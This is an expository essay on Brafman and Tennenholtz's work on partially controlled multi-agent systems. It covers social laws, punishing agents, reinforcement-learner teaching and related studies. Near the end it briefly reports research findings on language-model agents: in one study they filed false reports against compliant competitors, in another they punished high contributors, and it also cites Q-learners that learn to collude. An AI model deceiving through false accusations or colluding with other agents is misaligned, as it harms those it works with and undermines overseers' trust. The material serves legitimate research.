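# Brafman and Tennenholtz on partially controlled multi-agent systems

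## Agents the designer controls and agents the designer does not

A multi-agent system is a set of agents, such as robots or computer programs, that act in a shared environment and affect one another's results. Often no single person writes all of their programs. Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz named this situation in *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* (1996) and asked what a designer can do to make the whole system behave well when they can choose the programs of only some agents. A partially controlled multi-agent system contains controllable agents, whose programs the designer writes, and uncontrollable agents, which run programs written by someone else or learn by themselves.

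The paper appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in June 1996. Brafman, then at the University of British Columbia, received his doctorate from Stanford that year under the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, according to the curriculum vitae in Politecnico di Milano's *Ronen Brafman* (2009). Tennenholtz, at the Technion in Haifa, had worked with Shoham at Stanford on rules of conduct for groups of robots. That work later helped him win a research award. The citation, in ACM SIGAI's *Moshe Tennenholtz (2012 Autonomous Agents Research Award)* (2024), begins with "the first formal studies of social laws for multi-agent systems". The 1996 paper addresses a problem those studies had left open and borrows its central distinction from a different field.

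### Events that a controller cannot prevent

That field is control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering machines and processes. Some processes change in jumps at unpredictable moments, as when a machine breaks down, a customer joins a queue, or a network loses a packet of data. Engineers call such a process a discrete event system. Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), divide its events into controllable events, which a controller can prevent, and uncontrollable events, which it cannot. The controller, or supervisor, watches events as they happen and decides after each one which controllable events to block.

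Ramadge and Wonham's toy example is a maze of five rooms that holds a cat and a mouse. Each doorway serves only the cat or only the mouse, and the supervisor can open and close all of them except one of the cat's. The two animals must never share a room, and both must always be able to get back to where they started. Ramadge and Wonham compute the most permissive solution. If the cat leaves its room first, the supervisor shuts the mouse in and lets the cat roam the rest of the maze. If the mouse leaves first, the supervisor shuts the cat in and keeps the mouse to three of the rooms. The door that always stands open limits what the supervisor can achieve. In general, a supervisor can restrict a system to a set of permitted histories only if no uncontrollable event can turn a permitted history into one outside the set.

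Brafman and Tennenholtz apply control theory's division between controllable and uncontrollable events to agents. In control theory, an uncontrollable event has no motive behind it. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, describe such events as liable to occur, by chance or by the system's own "volition", whenever its current state allows them, so a supervisor has to be ready for all of them. A robot from another company is more predictable because somebody built it for a purpose, and a designer who knows that purpose can work out much of what the robot will do.

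### A rule that one designer ignores

The paper applies this to a problem from earlier work on robots. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) considered a planned Stanford building with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. Having one person program them all seemed unrealistic, and that person would have to rewrite everything whenever a robot joined or left. Letting the robots resolve each conflict as it arose was no better, since they might have to negotiate at every step. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed a compromise between the two, which they called a social law. A social law is a constraint on behavior that all agents are meant to follow so that the system works well. For example, if every robot keeps to the right of the path, they avoid head-on collisions without negotiating.

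They showed how much a good law can shorten trips on a square grid of $n$ rows and $n$ columns. A crude law sends all the robots along one fixed, snaking circuit through every point of the grid. This prevents collisions, but a robot may have to travel the whole circuit, on the order of $n^2$ steps, to reach a neighboring point. A subtler law sets up a coarse network of one-way roads, with priority rules at the junctions and a set route inside each block. If there are few robots relative to the size of the grid and they can sense their immediate neighbors, a trip that would take $t$ time units on an empty grid takes $t + 2n$, plus a term that grows more slowly than $n$. On a large grid, that is roughly three times the ideal for a destination $n$ steps away. Each programmer also remains free to plan routes.

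These guarantees hold only if every programmer obeys. Shoham and Tennenholtz said so and closed by asking how vulnerable such a society would be to "rogue agents".

Brafman and Tennenholtz illustrate that question with a story. A designer sets up a warehouse where agents from several designers fetch equipment. The designer builds some of the agents, which use and maintain the warehouse, and sets social laws for all agents: traffic rules and a requirement to return every tool to its storage area after use. The warehouse runs well until a new designer, under pressure from his employers to deliver better performance, builds a robot that maximizes its own results and ignores the rules. It leaves tools wherever it finishes with them to save itself the trip back, and other agents then fail at their tasks because the tools are missing.

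The robot in this story doesn't have to be clever. As Brafman and Tennenholtz point out, its designer only has to care about his own results and no one else's. Negotiated deals and protocols for reaching agreement have the same weakness as social laws when they assume that agents will do what they agreed to do. The weakness arises because a rule makes the agents who follow it predictable. Anyone who knows the rule about tools knows that the others will keep putting theirs back, and can build a robot that exploits this.

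One remedy is an authority that can force agents to comply. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997) assume such an authority in *On the emergence of social conventions*. Agents are offered a constraint that takes effect only if all of them accept it, and the authority then guarantees compliance. The warehouse designer has no such power over other people's robots, but does have some robots that will reliably follow their programs.

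### What the designer chooses and what the designer assumes

The designer cannot change the environment, the payoffs from each combination of actions, or the procedure by which the uncontrollable agents choose their actions. The designer chooses programs for the controllable agents so that all the agents, including the uncontrollable ones, behave as the designer wishes.

A supervisor in control theory would do this by blocking events, but the warehouse designer cannot stop a foreign robot from dropping a tool. Shoham and Tennenholtz noted in 1995 that a supervisor's restrictions leave the effect of each permitted event unchanged, whereas the result of one agent's action depends on what the other agents do. The designer's own robots can therefore change what the foreign robot gets from dropping the tool.

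Whether that makes any difference depends on how the foreign robot chooses. Brafman and Tennenholtz therefore make what they call a structural assumption about the uncontrollable agents, and work through two versions of it.

In one version the uncontrollable agent is an expected utility maximizer. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent, and expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Suppose a short aisle saves a robot 10 seconds when it is clear but delays it by 30 when another robot blocks the way. If the aisle is blocked one time in five, taking it saves $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 30 = 2$ seconds on average, so a maximizer takes it. If the aisle is blocked one time in three, taking it loses more than 3 seconds on average, so a maximizer takes the longer route. Such an agent responds to what it knows about the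 others in advance, so a credible announcement that the aisle will be busy is enough to make it take the longer route.

The other version is a reinforcement learner, an agent that starts with no information about the payoffs and learns by trial and error. It tries both aisles, keeps a running estimate of each one's payoff, and comes to favor the better one. Announcements don't affect it because only the payoffs it receives change its estimates, so a designer who wants to influence it must arrange those payoffs, round after round.

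Brafman and Tennenholtz chose these two kinds of agent, the maximizer and the learner, because game theory and decision theory treat them as the central models of an agent that acts on its own behalf. The designer influences the maximizer by threatening punishment and the learner by having a teacher play against it. Brafman and Tennenholtz also acknowledge other kinds of rational agent, such as those that consider only the worst possible outcome or try to keep their regret small. A technique designed for a maximizer or a learner is not guaranteed to work on an agent that chooses in some other way.

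### The repeated game

Both cases use the same mathematical model. In a game for $k$ players, each player has a list of possible actions, also called strategies. A joint strategy is one choice of action by every player, and a table lists each player's payoff for each joint strategy. In the repeated version, there are $n$ agents. In each round, $k$ of them are drawn at random, with all draws equally likely, and play the game once. The rounds continue with no fixed end, and an agent may act differently from one round to the next. In traffic, for example, two robots occasionally reach the same crossing. Each can drive on or yield, and if both drive on, they collide and both receive very low payoffs.

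The designer needs a standard for what counts as good behavior in such a system. Brafman and Tennenholtz call a joint strategy efficient if it gives the largest sum of payoffs. They also warn that adding up payoffs across agents is "a dangerous practice", since one agent's 2 may have nothing to do with another's. In their model the random draw makes it reasonable. Over many rounds every agent fills each of the $k$ roles equally often, so if all agents keep to a joint strategy with payoffs $p_1, \dots, p_k$, each of them can expect

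$$\frac{p_1 + \dots + p_k}{k}$$

per encounter. The joint strategy with the largest sum is then the one that every agent would choose for the whole population to follow. This argument needs the symmetry. In a warehouse where some robots only ever fetch and others only ever store, an efficient rule could favor one group permanently, and Brafman and Tennenholtz list the symmetry of the model among its limits.

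Brafman and Tennenholtz's first example is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, the standard game for studying cooperation. Two agents meet, and each plays strategy 1 or strategy 2. Each cell shows agent 1's payoff first and agent 2's second.

| | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays 1 | (2, 2) | (−10, 10) |
| Agent 1 plays 2 | (10, −10) | (−5, −5) |

Strategy 1 is cooperation, which in the warehouse would mean returning the tool. The two agents' payoffs sum to 4, 0, 0 and −10 in the four cells, so the efficient joint strategy is for both to play 1. A sensible designer makes that the law.

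A new designer who knows the law now adds an agent to the system. If the agent obeys, it gets 2 from each encounter with a law-abiding agent. If it plays strategy 2, it gets 10 and the other agent gets −10, so it gains 8 and the other agent loses 12 compared with obeying. Brafman and Tennenholtz call an agent that is not bound by the law "malicious", but "deviator" is a better word because self-interest is enough reason to break the law.

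An agent does better by deviating than by obeying the law, however many others deviate. Let $x$ be the share of deviators among the agents that a given agent may meet, and suppose that law-abiding agents always play strategy 1. An obedient agent then expects $2 - 12x$ per encounter and a deviator expects $10 - 15x$. The advantage of deviating is therefore $8 - 3x$, which falls from 8 to 5 as $x$ rises from 0 to 1. Once $x$ exceeds 8/15, deviators expect less than the 2 that everyone would get if all obeyed, but none of them can do better by going back to obeying the law.

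This process ends with everyone playing strategy 2, which is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can raise its own payoff by changing only its own action. An agent that switched to strategy 1 alone would get −10 instead of −5. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, because strategy 2 gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does. It yields 10 rather than 2 if the other plays strategy 1, and −5 rather than −10 if the other plays strategy 2. The efficient joint strategy is not an equilibrium, so the law cannot hold by itself among agents that maximize their own payoffs.

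Two years later, Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, considered whether the designer could write a better law. He calls a law stable only if no agent can secure more by breaking it while the other agent obeys, where the payoff an agent can "secure" is the worst that its action can bring. Some games have a stable law even though no single prescribed joint strategy would be stable, because a law may leave agents a choice among several actions. Other games have no stable law. For the game in the table above, no stable law guarantees both agents more than −5. If the law permits either agent to use strategy 2, the other can be sure of no more than −5. If the law forbids strategy 2 to both, each can be sure of 2, but an agent that breaks the law gets 10. The designer therefore has to leave the law as it is and change what happens to an agent that breaks it.

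## Enforcing a shared rule with punishing agents

Brafman and Tennenholtz propose programming some of the designer's own robots as punishing agents, which deter others from breaking the social law. A punishing agent follows the law until it sees, or learns from others, that an agent has broken it. It then lowers that agent's payoff as far as it can, even if this reduces its own. The designer hardwires this response so that nobody can change it, and tells everyone about it. A new designer can therefore work out in advance what payoff an agent would get by breaking the law. If that is lower than the payoff from obeying, an expected utility maximizer obeys, and the punishing agents never carry out the threat.

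Whether the threat works depends on how much harm a punishing agent can do and how often a deviator would meet one.

### The harshest punishment a designer can guarantee

A deviator will try to limit the damage, so the designer needs a punishment that works whatever the deviator does in reply. To find it, Brafman and Tennenholtz rewrite the game. Call the original game $g$, and let the punishing agent be player 1 and the deviator player 2. In the projected game $g_p$ both have the same strategies as before, but the punishing agent's payoff is now the deviator's original payoff with the sign reversed:

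$$P^{g_p}(s,t) = -P_2^{g}(s,t)$$

Here $s$ is the punishing agent's strategy and $t$ the deviator's. The projected game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains the other loses. The punishing agent's own original payoffs drop out, because its only aim is now to do harm. The prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 2 becomes this table of the punishing agent's payoffs:

| | Deviator plays 1 | Deviator plays 2 |
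|---|---|---|
| Punishing agent plays 1 | −2 | −10 |
| Punishing agent plays 2 | 10 | 5 |

Strategy 2 gives the punishing agent a higher payoff in either column. The deviator wants that payoff to be small, so it also plays strategy 2. The equilibrium value is 5, so the deviator gets −5.

In any two-player game, a punishing agent guarantees the harshest punishment it can by playing its equilibrium strategy in the projected game (Theorem 1 of the paper). Let $v$ be its equilibrium payoff in this zero-sum game. If the punishing agent plays its equilibrium strategy, the deviator cannot gain by leaving its own, so it gets at most $-v$. If the deviator plays its equilibrium strategy, the punishing agent cannot gain by switching, and since the game is zero-sum, it cannot harm the deviator any further. The deviator then gets at least $-v$. The punishing agent can therefore hold the deviator to $-v$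 and no lower. When the punishing agent is player 2, the same argument applies to the game with the roles swapped, $g^T$.

The equilibrium strategy may be random. Suppose a deviator can take either of two aisles, and gets 10 if its aisle is clear and −10 if a punishing agent blocks it. If the punishing agent always blocks the same aisle, the deviator takes the other and gets 10. If the punishing agent tosses a coin to choose which aisle to block, the deviator's average payoff is 0.

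Game theorists already used this quantity. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, call the lowest payoff that the other players can force on a player its reservation value. They show that two sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player more than its reservation value. Brafman and Tennenholtz add the design question of how few punishing agents are enough.

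### How many punishing agents it takes

Suppose there are $n$ agents, of which $p$ are punishing agents. Let $b$ and $b'$ be the most that a deviator can get from a law-abiding agent in the role of player 1 and of player 2. Let $e$ and $e'$ be what the law gives the two players, and $v$ and $v'$ the equilibrium values of the two projected games. Corollary 1 states that a punishing strategy exists exactly when

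$$\frac{n-1-p}{n-1}(b+b') - \frac{p}{n-1}(v+v') < e+e'$$

A deviator plays each role half the time, so the left side is twice its expected payoff per encounter. The right side is twice what the law gives. The formula assumes the best case for a deviator, in which every agent that does not punish obeys the law. It also assumes that two deviators who meet get, on average, what the law would have given them.

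The condition becomes simpler when both roles have the same payoffs. Write $q = p/(n-1)$ for the punisher share, the fraction of the agents a deviator may meet that are punishing agents. Then the requirement is $(1-q)b - qv < e$, which rearranges to

$$q > \frac{b-e}{(b-e)+(e+v)} = \frac{\text{gain from cheating}}{\text{gain from cheating} + \text{loss under punishment}}$$

In the first prisoner's dilemma, the gain is $10 - 2 = 8$ and the loss is $2 - (-5) = 7$. Brafman and Tennenholtz give the result as a ratio of more than 8 punishing agents to 7 conforming ones, so punishing agents must make up more than 8/15 of the agents a deviator may meet. If there are 100 such agents, at least 54 must be punishing agents. With 54, a deviator expects $0.46 \times 10 - 0.54 \times 5 = 1.90$ per encounter, slightly less than the 2 it would get by obeying. With 53, it expects 2.05, so it deviates.

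A harsher punishment lowers the required share of punishing agents. If punishing agents had a further action that left a deviator with −30 whatever it did, the loss would be 32 and the required share would fall to just over $8/40$, or 21 agents in 100. But if the deviator got −30 only when both agents played strategy 2, it would avoid that outcome by playing strategy 1 against a punishing agent, which would leave it with −10. The loss would then be 12, and the share would have to exceed 2/5.

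### Choosing the law that tempts least

The designer can also reduce the gain from cheating by choosing a different law. Brafman and Tennenholtz show this with a second prisoner's dilemma, identical to the first except that mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff of zero.

| | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays 1 | (0, 0) | (−10, 10) |
| Agent 1 plays 2 | (10, −10) | (−5, −5) |

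Three joint strategies are now efficient, because the payoffs of (1,1), (1,2) and (2,1) each sum to 0. Since the random draw gives each agent both roles equally often, every agent averages 0 under all three laws. The laws differ in how much an agent can gain by cheating. Under the law (1,1), either player can gain 10 by switching to strategy 2, so $b + b' = 20$. Under the law (2,1), player 1 cannot improve on its payoff of 10, and player 2 can improve from −10 to −5, so $b + b' = 5$.

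Brafman and Tennenholtz make only this comparison, but their formula also gives the share of punishing agents, $q$, that each law needs. For (1,1), $20(1-q) - 10q < 0$, so $q$ must be above 2/3. For (2,1), $5(1-q) - 10q < 0$, so $q$ must be above 1/3. Out of 100 other agents, the designer needs 67 punishing agents for (1,1) and 34 for (2,1), although both laws give the same average payoff.

A law like (2,1) resembles a priority rule at a crossing, where one robot goes first and the other waits. It works only if both robots can tell which role they have and the roles even out over time.

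### Detecting the right agent

All these numbers depend on punishing agents recognizing every deviator and never mistaking a law-abiding agent for one. Brafman and Tennenholtz assume that punishing agents either watch the encounters or receive reports of them, and acknowledge that this makes the agents harder to program. The required share of punishing agents is inversely proportional to the fraction of deviators they recognize, so if they recognize only 80 percent of the deviators they meet, the 8/15 rises to 2/3.

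False accusations also lower the reward for obeying. In the first prisoner's dilemma, a law-abiding agent punished by mistake plays strategy 1 against strategy 2 and gets −10, which is worse than the −5 that a punished deviator gets. If punishing agents make this mistake in a quarter of their encounters with law-abiding agents, obeying yields $2 - 3q$ on average and cheating yields $10 - 15q$. The share of punishing agents, $q$, must then exceed 2/3 for obeying to yield more than cheating, even if they catch every deviator.

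One response is to choose plans that let agents detect cheating. In *On Stable Multi-Agent Behavior in Face of Uncertainty*, Tennenholtz (1997) considers two agents that each see only part of what happens. He looks for joint plans that achieve the designer's goal and let each agent notice any deviation by the other that defeats it. An algorithm can quickly check whether a given plan has this property, but finding such a plan is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly for all large problems. The problem becomes easier if agents must notice every deviation within a fixed number of steps, because an efficient algorithm can then find a suitable plan whenever one exists.

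Detection is harder when it relies on reports from agents that compete with one another. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated populations of language-model agents that marketed products, competed as chatbot services or shared a fishery. Half the agents complied with the norms. In one condition, the other half were models trained on unrelated bad advice and insecure code. The simplest enforcement mechanism removed any agent that was reported. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, the badly trained agents filed many false reports against competitors, and the mechanism removed compliant agents almost as fast as badly trained ones. In the fishery, the badly trained agents' reports were mostly accurate, probably because a rival that overfishes leaves less for everyone.

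The most dependable remedy that Ye and Steinhardt tested gives each agent a reliability score. Reports from agents with low scores count for less, and each false report carries a heavier penalty than the one before. With a penalty factor of 3, one false report lowers a starting score of 2/3 to 1/3, and a second lowers it to 1/6. This mechanism ranked first or second in 11 of 12 combinations of environment and adversary. Removing every agent whose report failed a check did better in some combinations, but in one it did worse than chance because it treated honest mistakes as harshly as abuse.

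### Punishment that hits the law-abiding

Brafman and Tennenholtz describe the punishment in the first prisoner's dilemma as playing strategy 2 "from now on". If punishing agents did this to everyone they met, they would harm the law-abiding agents they are there to protect. Once the punishment started, a law-abiding agent that may meet 54 punishing agents and 46 law-abiding ones would expect $0.46 \times 2 - 0.54 \times 10 = -4.48$ per encounter. A deviator would expect 1.90, so obeying the law would be the worse choice. Corollary 1 avoids this only because it is based on obedient agents receiving their full payoff, which requires punishing agents to keep cooperating with them.

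*Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) surveys economic models without such targeting, in which players meet at random and cannot recognize one another. Patient players can sustain cooperation through contagion, where anyone who meets a defector defects from then on. A single defection then eventually ends cooperation throughout the population. This threat deters rational players, but if each player has even a small independent chance of being a type that always defects, average payoffs in a large enough population stay close to those of universal defection. Wolitzky concludes that large groups need sanctions aimed at individuals, and therefore a good deal of information about who did what.

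That information has to include the reason for an action, because an onlooker who sees a punishing agent play strategy 2 could take it for a deviator and punish it in turn. In models of very large populations, records of a partner's past actions alone cannot support cooperation in any strict equilibrium (one in which each player would lose by changing its action) if a player gains more by cheating a cooperator than by defending itself against a cheat. The first prisoner's dilemma is such a game, since the two gains are 8 and 5. Records that also show what the partner's opponents did can solve the problem. An option to walk away from an encounter can also solve it, because nobody is tempted to walk away from a cooperator. A designer who writes all the punishing agents can more simply let them identify themselves to one another and share a list of deviators.

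### Whether the threat deters

A threat influences only agents whose designers know about it and take it into account, so Brafman and Tennenholtz insist on common knowledge. The number of punishing agents needed also depends on how the other agents make decisions. An agent that judges each action by its worst outcome obeys the law if it might meet even one punishing agent, provided that obeying is safe. No number of punishing agents will influence an agent that ignores consequences.

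Language-model agents may not respond as a maximizer would. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports an experiment with a public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a common pot.

In human groups, letting players pay to punish one another usually sustains contributions. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* found that it slightly lowered contributions among the models tested. Models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters also punished higher contributors more. This is only weak evidence against deterrence, because the models were small and chose their own targets. When contributing attracts punishment, even a perfect maximizer has a reason to contribute less. Punishing agents with a fixed program would not mistakenly target high contributors.

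### Carrying out a costly threat

A threat is credible only if the agent that makes it would carry it out. In the prisoner's dilemma it would, since an agent facing a deviator gets −5 by punishing and −10 by continuing to cooperate. In other settings, punishing can require a sacrifice, as when a robot neglects its own deliveries to block an aisle. Fudenberg and Maskin point out that self-interested players may not want to go through with a punishment. They propose punishing for a limited time, punishing those who fail to punish, and, in larger groups, rewarding those who do punish.

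Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Sustaining Cooperation* (2018) studies specialized enforcers who need incentives to punish. When their punishments are effective enough, the best arrangement is for enforcers to punish a deviator once, as hard as they can, after which everyone returns to cooperation. Enforcers do this because cooperation collapses if one of them fails to punish. Having ordinary members also withdraw cooperation from the deviator would backfire, because enforcers would then have less future cooperation to protect.

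Agents left to themselves may not enforce a shared rule. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) describes punishment among language-model agents as a second-order dilemma in which everyone benefits from enforcement but the enforcer bears the burden. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), language-model agents deliberated about their own rules in 30 runs and never proposed that agents pay to punish one another. They preferred penalties administered by the simulation or an overseer. An evolutionary search over rules did produce a peer-punishment rule.

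Hardwiring moves the dilemma from the punishing agents to their designer. The agents carry out the punishment regardless of the loss, but the designer bears that loss and may be tempted to switch the punishment off. Other designers have to believe that this cannot happen. Another drawback of permanent punishment is that a malfunction can trigger it. Brafman and Tennenholtz assume that their reliable agents never fail by accident, but a foreign robot may drop a tool because its gripper is faulty, not because it is programmed to cheat. Punishing it once and then cooperating again, as Acemoglu and Wolitzky recommend, limits the damage.

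### Deviators that work together

Brafman and Tennenholtz assume that deviators are "loners" who act alone, and they list this among the limits of their model. In the first prisoner's dilemma, deviators gain nothing extra by colluding during an encounter, because two deviators that meet can share at most 4, the same as two law-abiding agents. The required ratio of punishing to conforming agents therefore stays at 8 to 7. Sharing information is more dangerous, because deviators that tell one another which agents punish can behave well in front of those agents and cheat the rest, unless the law-abiding agents report what happens to them.

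In games with more than two players, deviators can also act together in a single encounter, which Theorem 1 does not cover. Computer scientists have defined stronger punishments for such cases. *Rational Agreement in the Presence of Crash Faults* (2021) uses a strategy with which $t+1$ players can lower the payoffs of $k$ deviators, where $t$ is the maximum number of faulty players. The survey *Computer Science and Game Theory* describes one that works if all but $k+t$ players use it. Not every game has such a strategy, and using it leaves every player worse off than in equilibrium, including those who did not deviate.

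### Laws that need fewer punishing agents

Even if every other assumption holds, the designer may not be able to supply more than half of the agents. The designer needs to supply fewer if agents have little reason to break the law. Under the stable social laws that Tennenholtz proposed in 1998, an agent that judges each action by its worst outcome gains nothing by breaking them.

In one example, two agents each choose among actions A, B, C and D. Both do reasonably well if they keep to A and B. A law that prescribes one action to each agent fails, because an agent does better with D if it knows the other will play A, and better with C if it knows the other will play B. A law that only forbids C and D is stable, because C does badly against A and D does badly against B, so an agent that breaks the law without knowing what the other will do risks a loss.

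An expected utility maximizer weighs that risk against the possible gain, so it may still need deterrence. Suppose that an agent gets 1 for obeying, that a deviator gets 4 for a correct guess and −1 for a wrong one, and that a punishing agent can hold a deviator to −1. If the law prescribes a single action, a deviator gains 3 against a law-abiding agent and loses 2 against a punishing one, so the share of punishing agents must exceed 3/5. If law-abiding agents choose A and B equally often, a deviator gets 1.5 on average against them, a gain of 0.5, and the share need only exceed 1/5. With the same mix, if a correct guess yielded 3 instead of 4, deviating would gain nothing and the designer would need no punishing agents.

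In the first prisoner's dilemma, however, no stable law guarantees both agents more than −5. In other games, a stable law may exist but be hard to find. Tennenholtz proved that the search is NP-complete in general, though it becomes manageable when one agent has far fewer actions than the other. A designer who cannot find a stable law can still choose the available law that agents gain least by breaking, and supply enough punishing agents to outweigh that gain.

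## Teaching a learning agent by playing against it

A reinforcement learner responds to payoffs, not threats, so the designer has to influence it through play. Brafman and Tennenholtz use a teacher, a controllable agent that knows the game and plays it repeatedly against the learning agent, the student. They call this embedded teaching because the teacher can influence the student only through its own moves in the environment they share. For example, a robot that knows a building could teach a newcomer by blocking it whenever it heads in the wrong direction.

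### Which games a teacher can teach

Suppose that teacher and student each have two actions, and that the teacher wants the student to settle on action 1. If teaching costs the teacher nothing, only the student's payoffs matter:

| | Teacher plays I | Teacher plays II |
|---|---|---|
| Student plays 1 | $a$ | $b$ |
| Student plays 2 | $c$ | $d$ |

If $a > c$ and $b > d$, action 1 gives the student a higher payoff whatever the teacher does, so the student will learn to play it without help. The teacher can only speed this up, by always playing the column with the larger gap between the student's two payoffs.

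If action 1 gives the student a higher payoff in just one column, the teacher plays that column every time. Brafman and Tennenholtz call this preemption. For example, to teach a student to drive on the right, the teacher always drives on the right, so that driving on the left leads to collisions.

In other games, teaching is impossible. If action 2 gives the student a payoff of 5 or 6, depending on the teacher's move, and action 1 gives 3 or −2, no teacher can make action 1 the better choice.

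Apart from ties and relabeled actions, the only case left is $c > a > d > b$. Action 2 gives the student a higher payoff in both columns, so preemption fails. However, $a > d$, so action 1 would give the higher payoff if the teacher could play I whenever the student plays 1, and II whenever it plays 2. But both move at the same time, so the teacher has to predict the student's move.

These are the student's payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma, with 1 and I as cooperation and 2 and II as defection. Brafman and Tennenholtz used the following version in their experiments:

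| | Teacher cooperates | Teacher defects |
|---|---|---|
| Student cooperates | 10 | −13 |
| Student defects | 13 | −6 |

The student gets 3 more by defecting than by cooperating if the teacher always cooperates, and 7 more if the teacher always defects. If the teacher matches the student's moves perfectly, the student gets 10 for cooperating and −6 for defecting.

### The best possible teacher

How well a teacher can predict the student depends on what it knows about the student's learning. Brafman and Tennenholtz first consider a teacher that knows everything relevant, and treat its task as a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions. At each step, a decision maker observes the current state, receives a reward that depends on that state, and chooses an action. The state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state. The decision maker aims to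 maximize the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less.

In teaching, the state is the student's internal state $s$, such as its current estimates of what each action pays. The model rests on three assumptions:

- The student's next state, $\tau(s, a_s, a_t)$, depends only on its present state, its own action $a_s$ and the teacher's action $a_t$.
- The student chooses action $a_s$ with a probability $\rho(s, a_s)$ that depends only on its state.
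- The teacher knows that state, for instance because it knows how the student started and simulates its learning.

Let $u(a_s)$ be the value to the designer of a student's action, here 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. The transition probabilities and rewards are then

$$P(s,s',a_t)=\sum_{a_s:\,\tau(s,a_s,a_t)=s'}\rho(s,a_s), \qquad U(s)=\sum_{a_s}\rho(s,a_s)\,u(a_s)$$

Theorem 2 states that the best policy in this decision process is the best teaching policy. This follows because the expected reward in any round equals the probability that the student cooperates in that round, so a policy that maximizes the discounted sum of rewards also maximizes discounted cooperation. Standard algorithms can find such a policy if the number of states is manageable.

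The theorem also implies that no teacher, including one that knows less, can get more cooperation out of a student than the best policy does. The value of that policy therefore measures how far any teacher can influence the student.

The same approach can measure how exploitable a learner is. Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin (2024), in *Strategizing against Q-learners*, study players who know their opponents' learning algorithm and exploit it. Arslantas et al. also treat the learners' estimates as the state, and they group similar estimates to make the calculation feasible.

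### A student that sees only its own payoffs

Brafman and Tennenholtz tested their teachers on two kinds of student. The simpler one, the blind Q-learner, cannot see the teacher's actions or remember its own. It keeps one running value $q$ for each action. When it plays action $a$ and receives payoff $R$, it updates that value by

$$q_{\text{new}}(a) = (1-\alpha)\,q_{\text{old}}(a) + \alpha R$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.1, so a payoff of −13 moves a value of 0 to −1.3. The student then chooses each action with probability

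$$P(a) = \frac{e^{q(a)/T}}{\sum_{a'} e^{q(a')/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, which fixes how randomly it chooses. If cooperation has a value 3 points higher than defection, the student cooperates about 95 percent of the time at temperature 1, but only 57 percent at temperature 10.

This student's state consists of two numbers. Brafman and Tennenholtz divided the possible pairs of values into about 40,000 states and computed a near-optimal policy for the teacher, which took 12 hours on a workstation of the time. On average over 100 runs, the student almost always cooperated at temperatures of 1 or less. Cooperation fell sharply at around 2.5, because a more random student is harder to predict. Since the policy was near-optimal, a better teacher could not have avoided much of this drop.

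Teachers without access to the student's values did much worse. Tit-for-Tat, which repeats the student's previous action, gave poor results. It relies on the student usually doing the same thing twice in a row. When a student that has been defecting tries cooperating, Tit-for-Tat defects in response to the previous defection, and the student gets −13. The student's value for cooperating may then fall so low that it seldom tries again. A more lenient version, which defects only after two defections in a row, did better but was still disappointing.

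Brafman and Tennenholtz also paired the student with a second blind Q-learner in place of a teacher. At low temperatures cooperation approached 80 percent, though the pair never settled into consistent cooperation. The near-optimal policy did better at every temperature.

Designers usually start a learner at a high temperature so that it explores, then lower it. Brafman and Tennenholtz started at 75 and in each round multiplied the temperature by 0.9 and added 0.05. The temperature fell below 1 after about 50 rounds and eventually reached 0.5. The near-optimal policy remained very successful because the student spent nearly all of its 10,000 rounds at temperatures where the teacher could predict it.

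### A student that counts future payoffs

The second kind of student, the Q-learner, sees the teacher's actions and remembers the last joint action. It therefore has four states, one for each combination of moves, and keeps a value for each action in each state. Its update rule includes what it expects to get later:

$$q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(R + \gamma V(s')\bigr)$$

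Here $s'$ is the next state, $V(s')$ is the student's highest value for any action in that state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, set at 0.9, so a payoff one round away counts for 90 percent of an immediate one.

Computing the best teaching policy for this student was infeasible because the teacher would have to track eight values and the current state, which gives about $10^{18}$ states at a similar level of detail. Tit-for-Tat requires no such computation, and it worked very well with this student. Cooperation rose with temperature and was close to 100 percent above temperature 3.

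Tit-for-Tat succeeds here because it responds to a defection one round later, and this student takes the next round into account. If the student always cooperates, it gets 10 in every round, a discounted total of 100. If it always defects, it gets 13 once and −6 from then on, a total of −41. Even a student already stuck in mutual defection gains by switching to cooperation. It gets −13 once and 10 in every later round, a total of 77, compared with −60 if it keeps defecting. A blind Q-learner credits each action only with its immediate payoff, so it never connects the −6 or −13 with the defection that led to it.

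Teaching the student resembles deterring rational agents with punishing agents, except that the student has to experience the punishment before it can respond. It also has to experiment to discover the reward for cooperating. At very low temperatures the student experimented too little, and a second Q-learner induced more cooperation than Tit-for-Tat did. The second Q-learner also did better than Tit-for-Tat when the temperature fell over time, probably for the same reason, since the temperature drops below 3 after 33 rounds under that schedule.

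Later theory helps explain how two Q-learners can reach cooperation without a teacher. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) gives conditions under which they learn a strategy called Pavlov, which cooperates when both players made the same move in the previous round. They can learn it even if both start out always defecting. The proof assumes that the learner plays against itself. In simulations without that assumption, cooperation still emerges most of the time.

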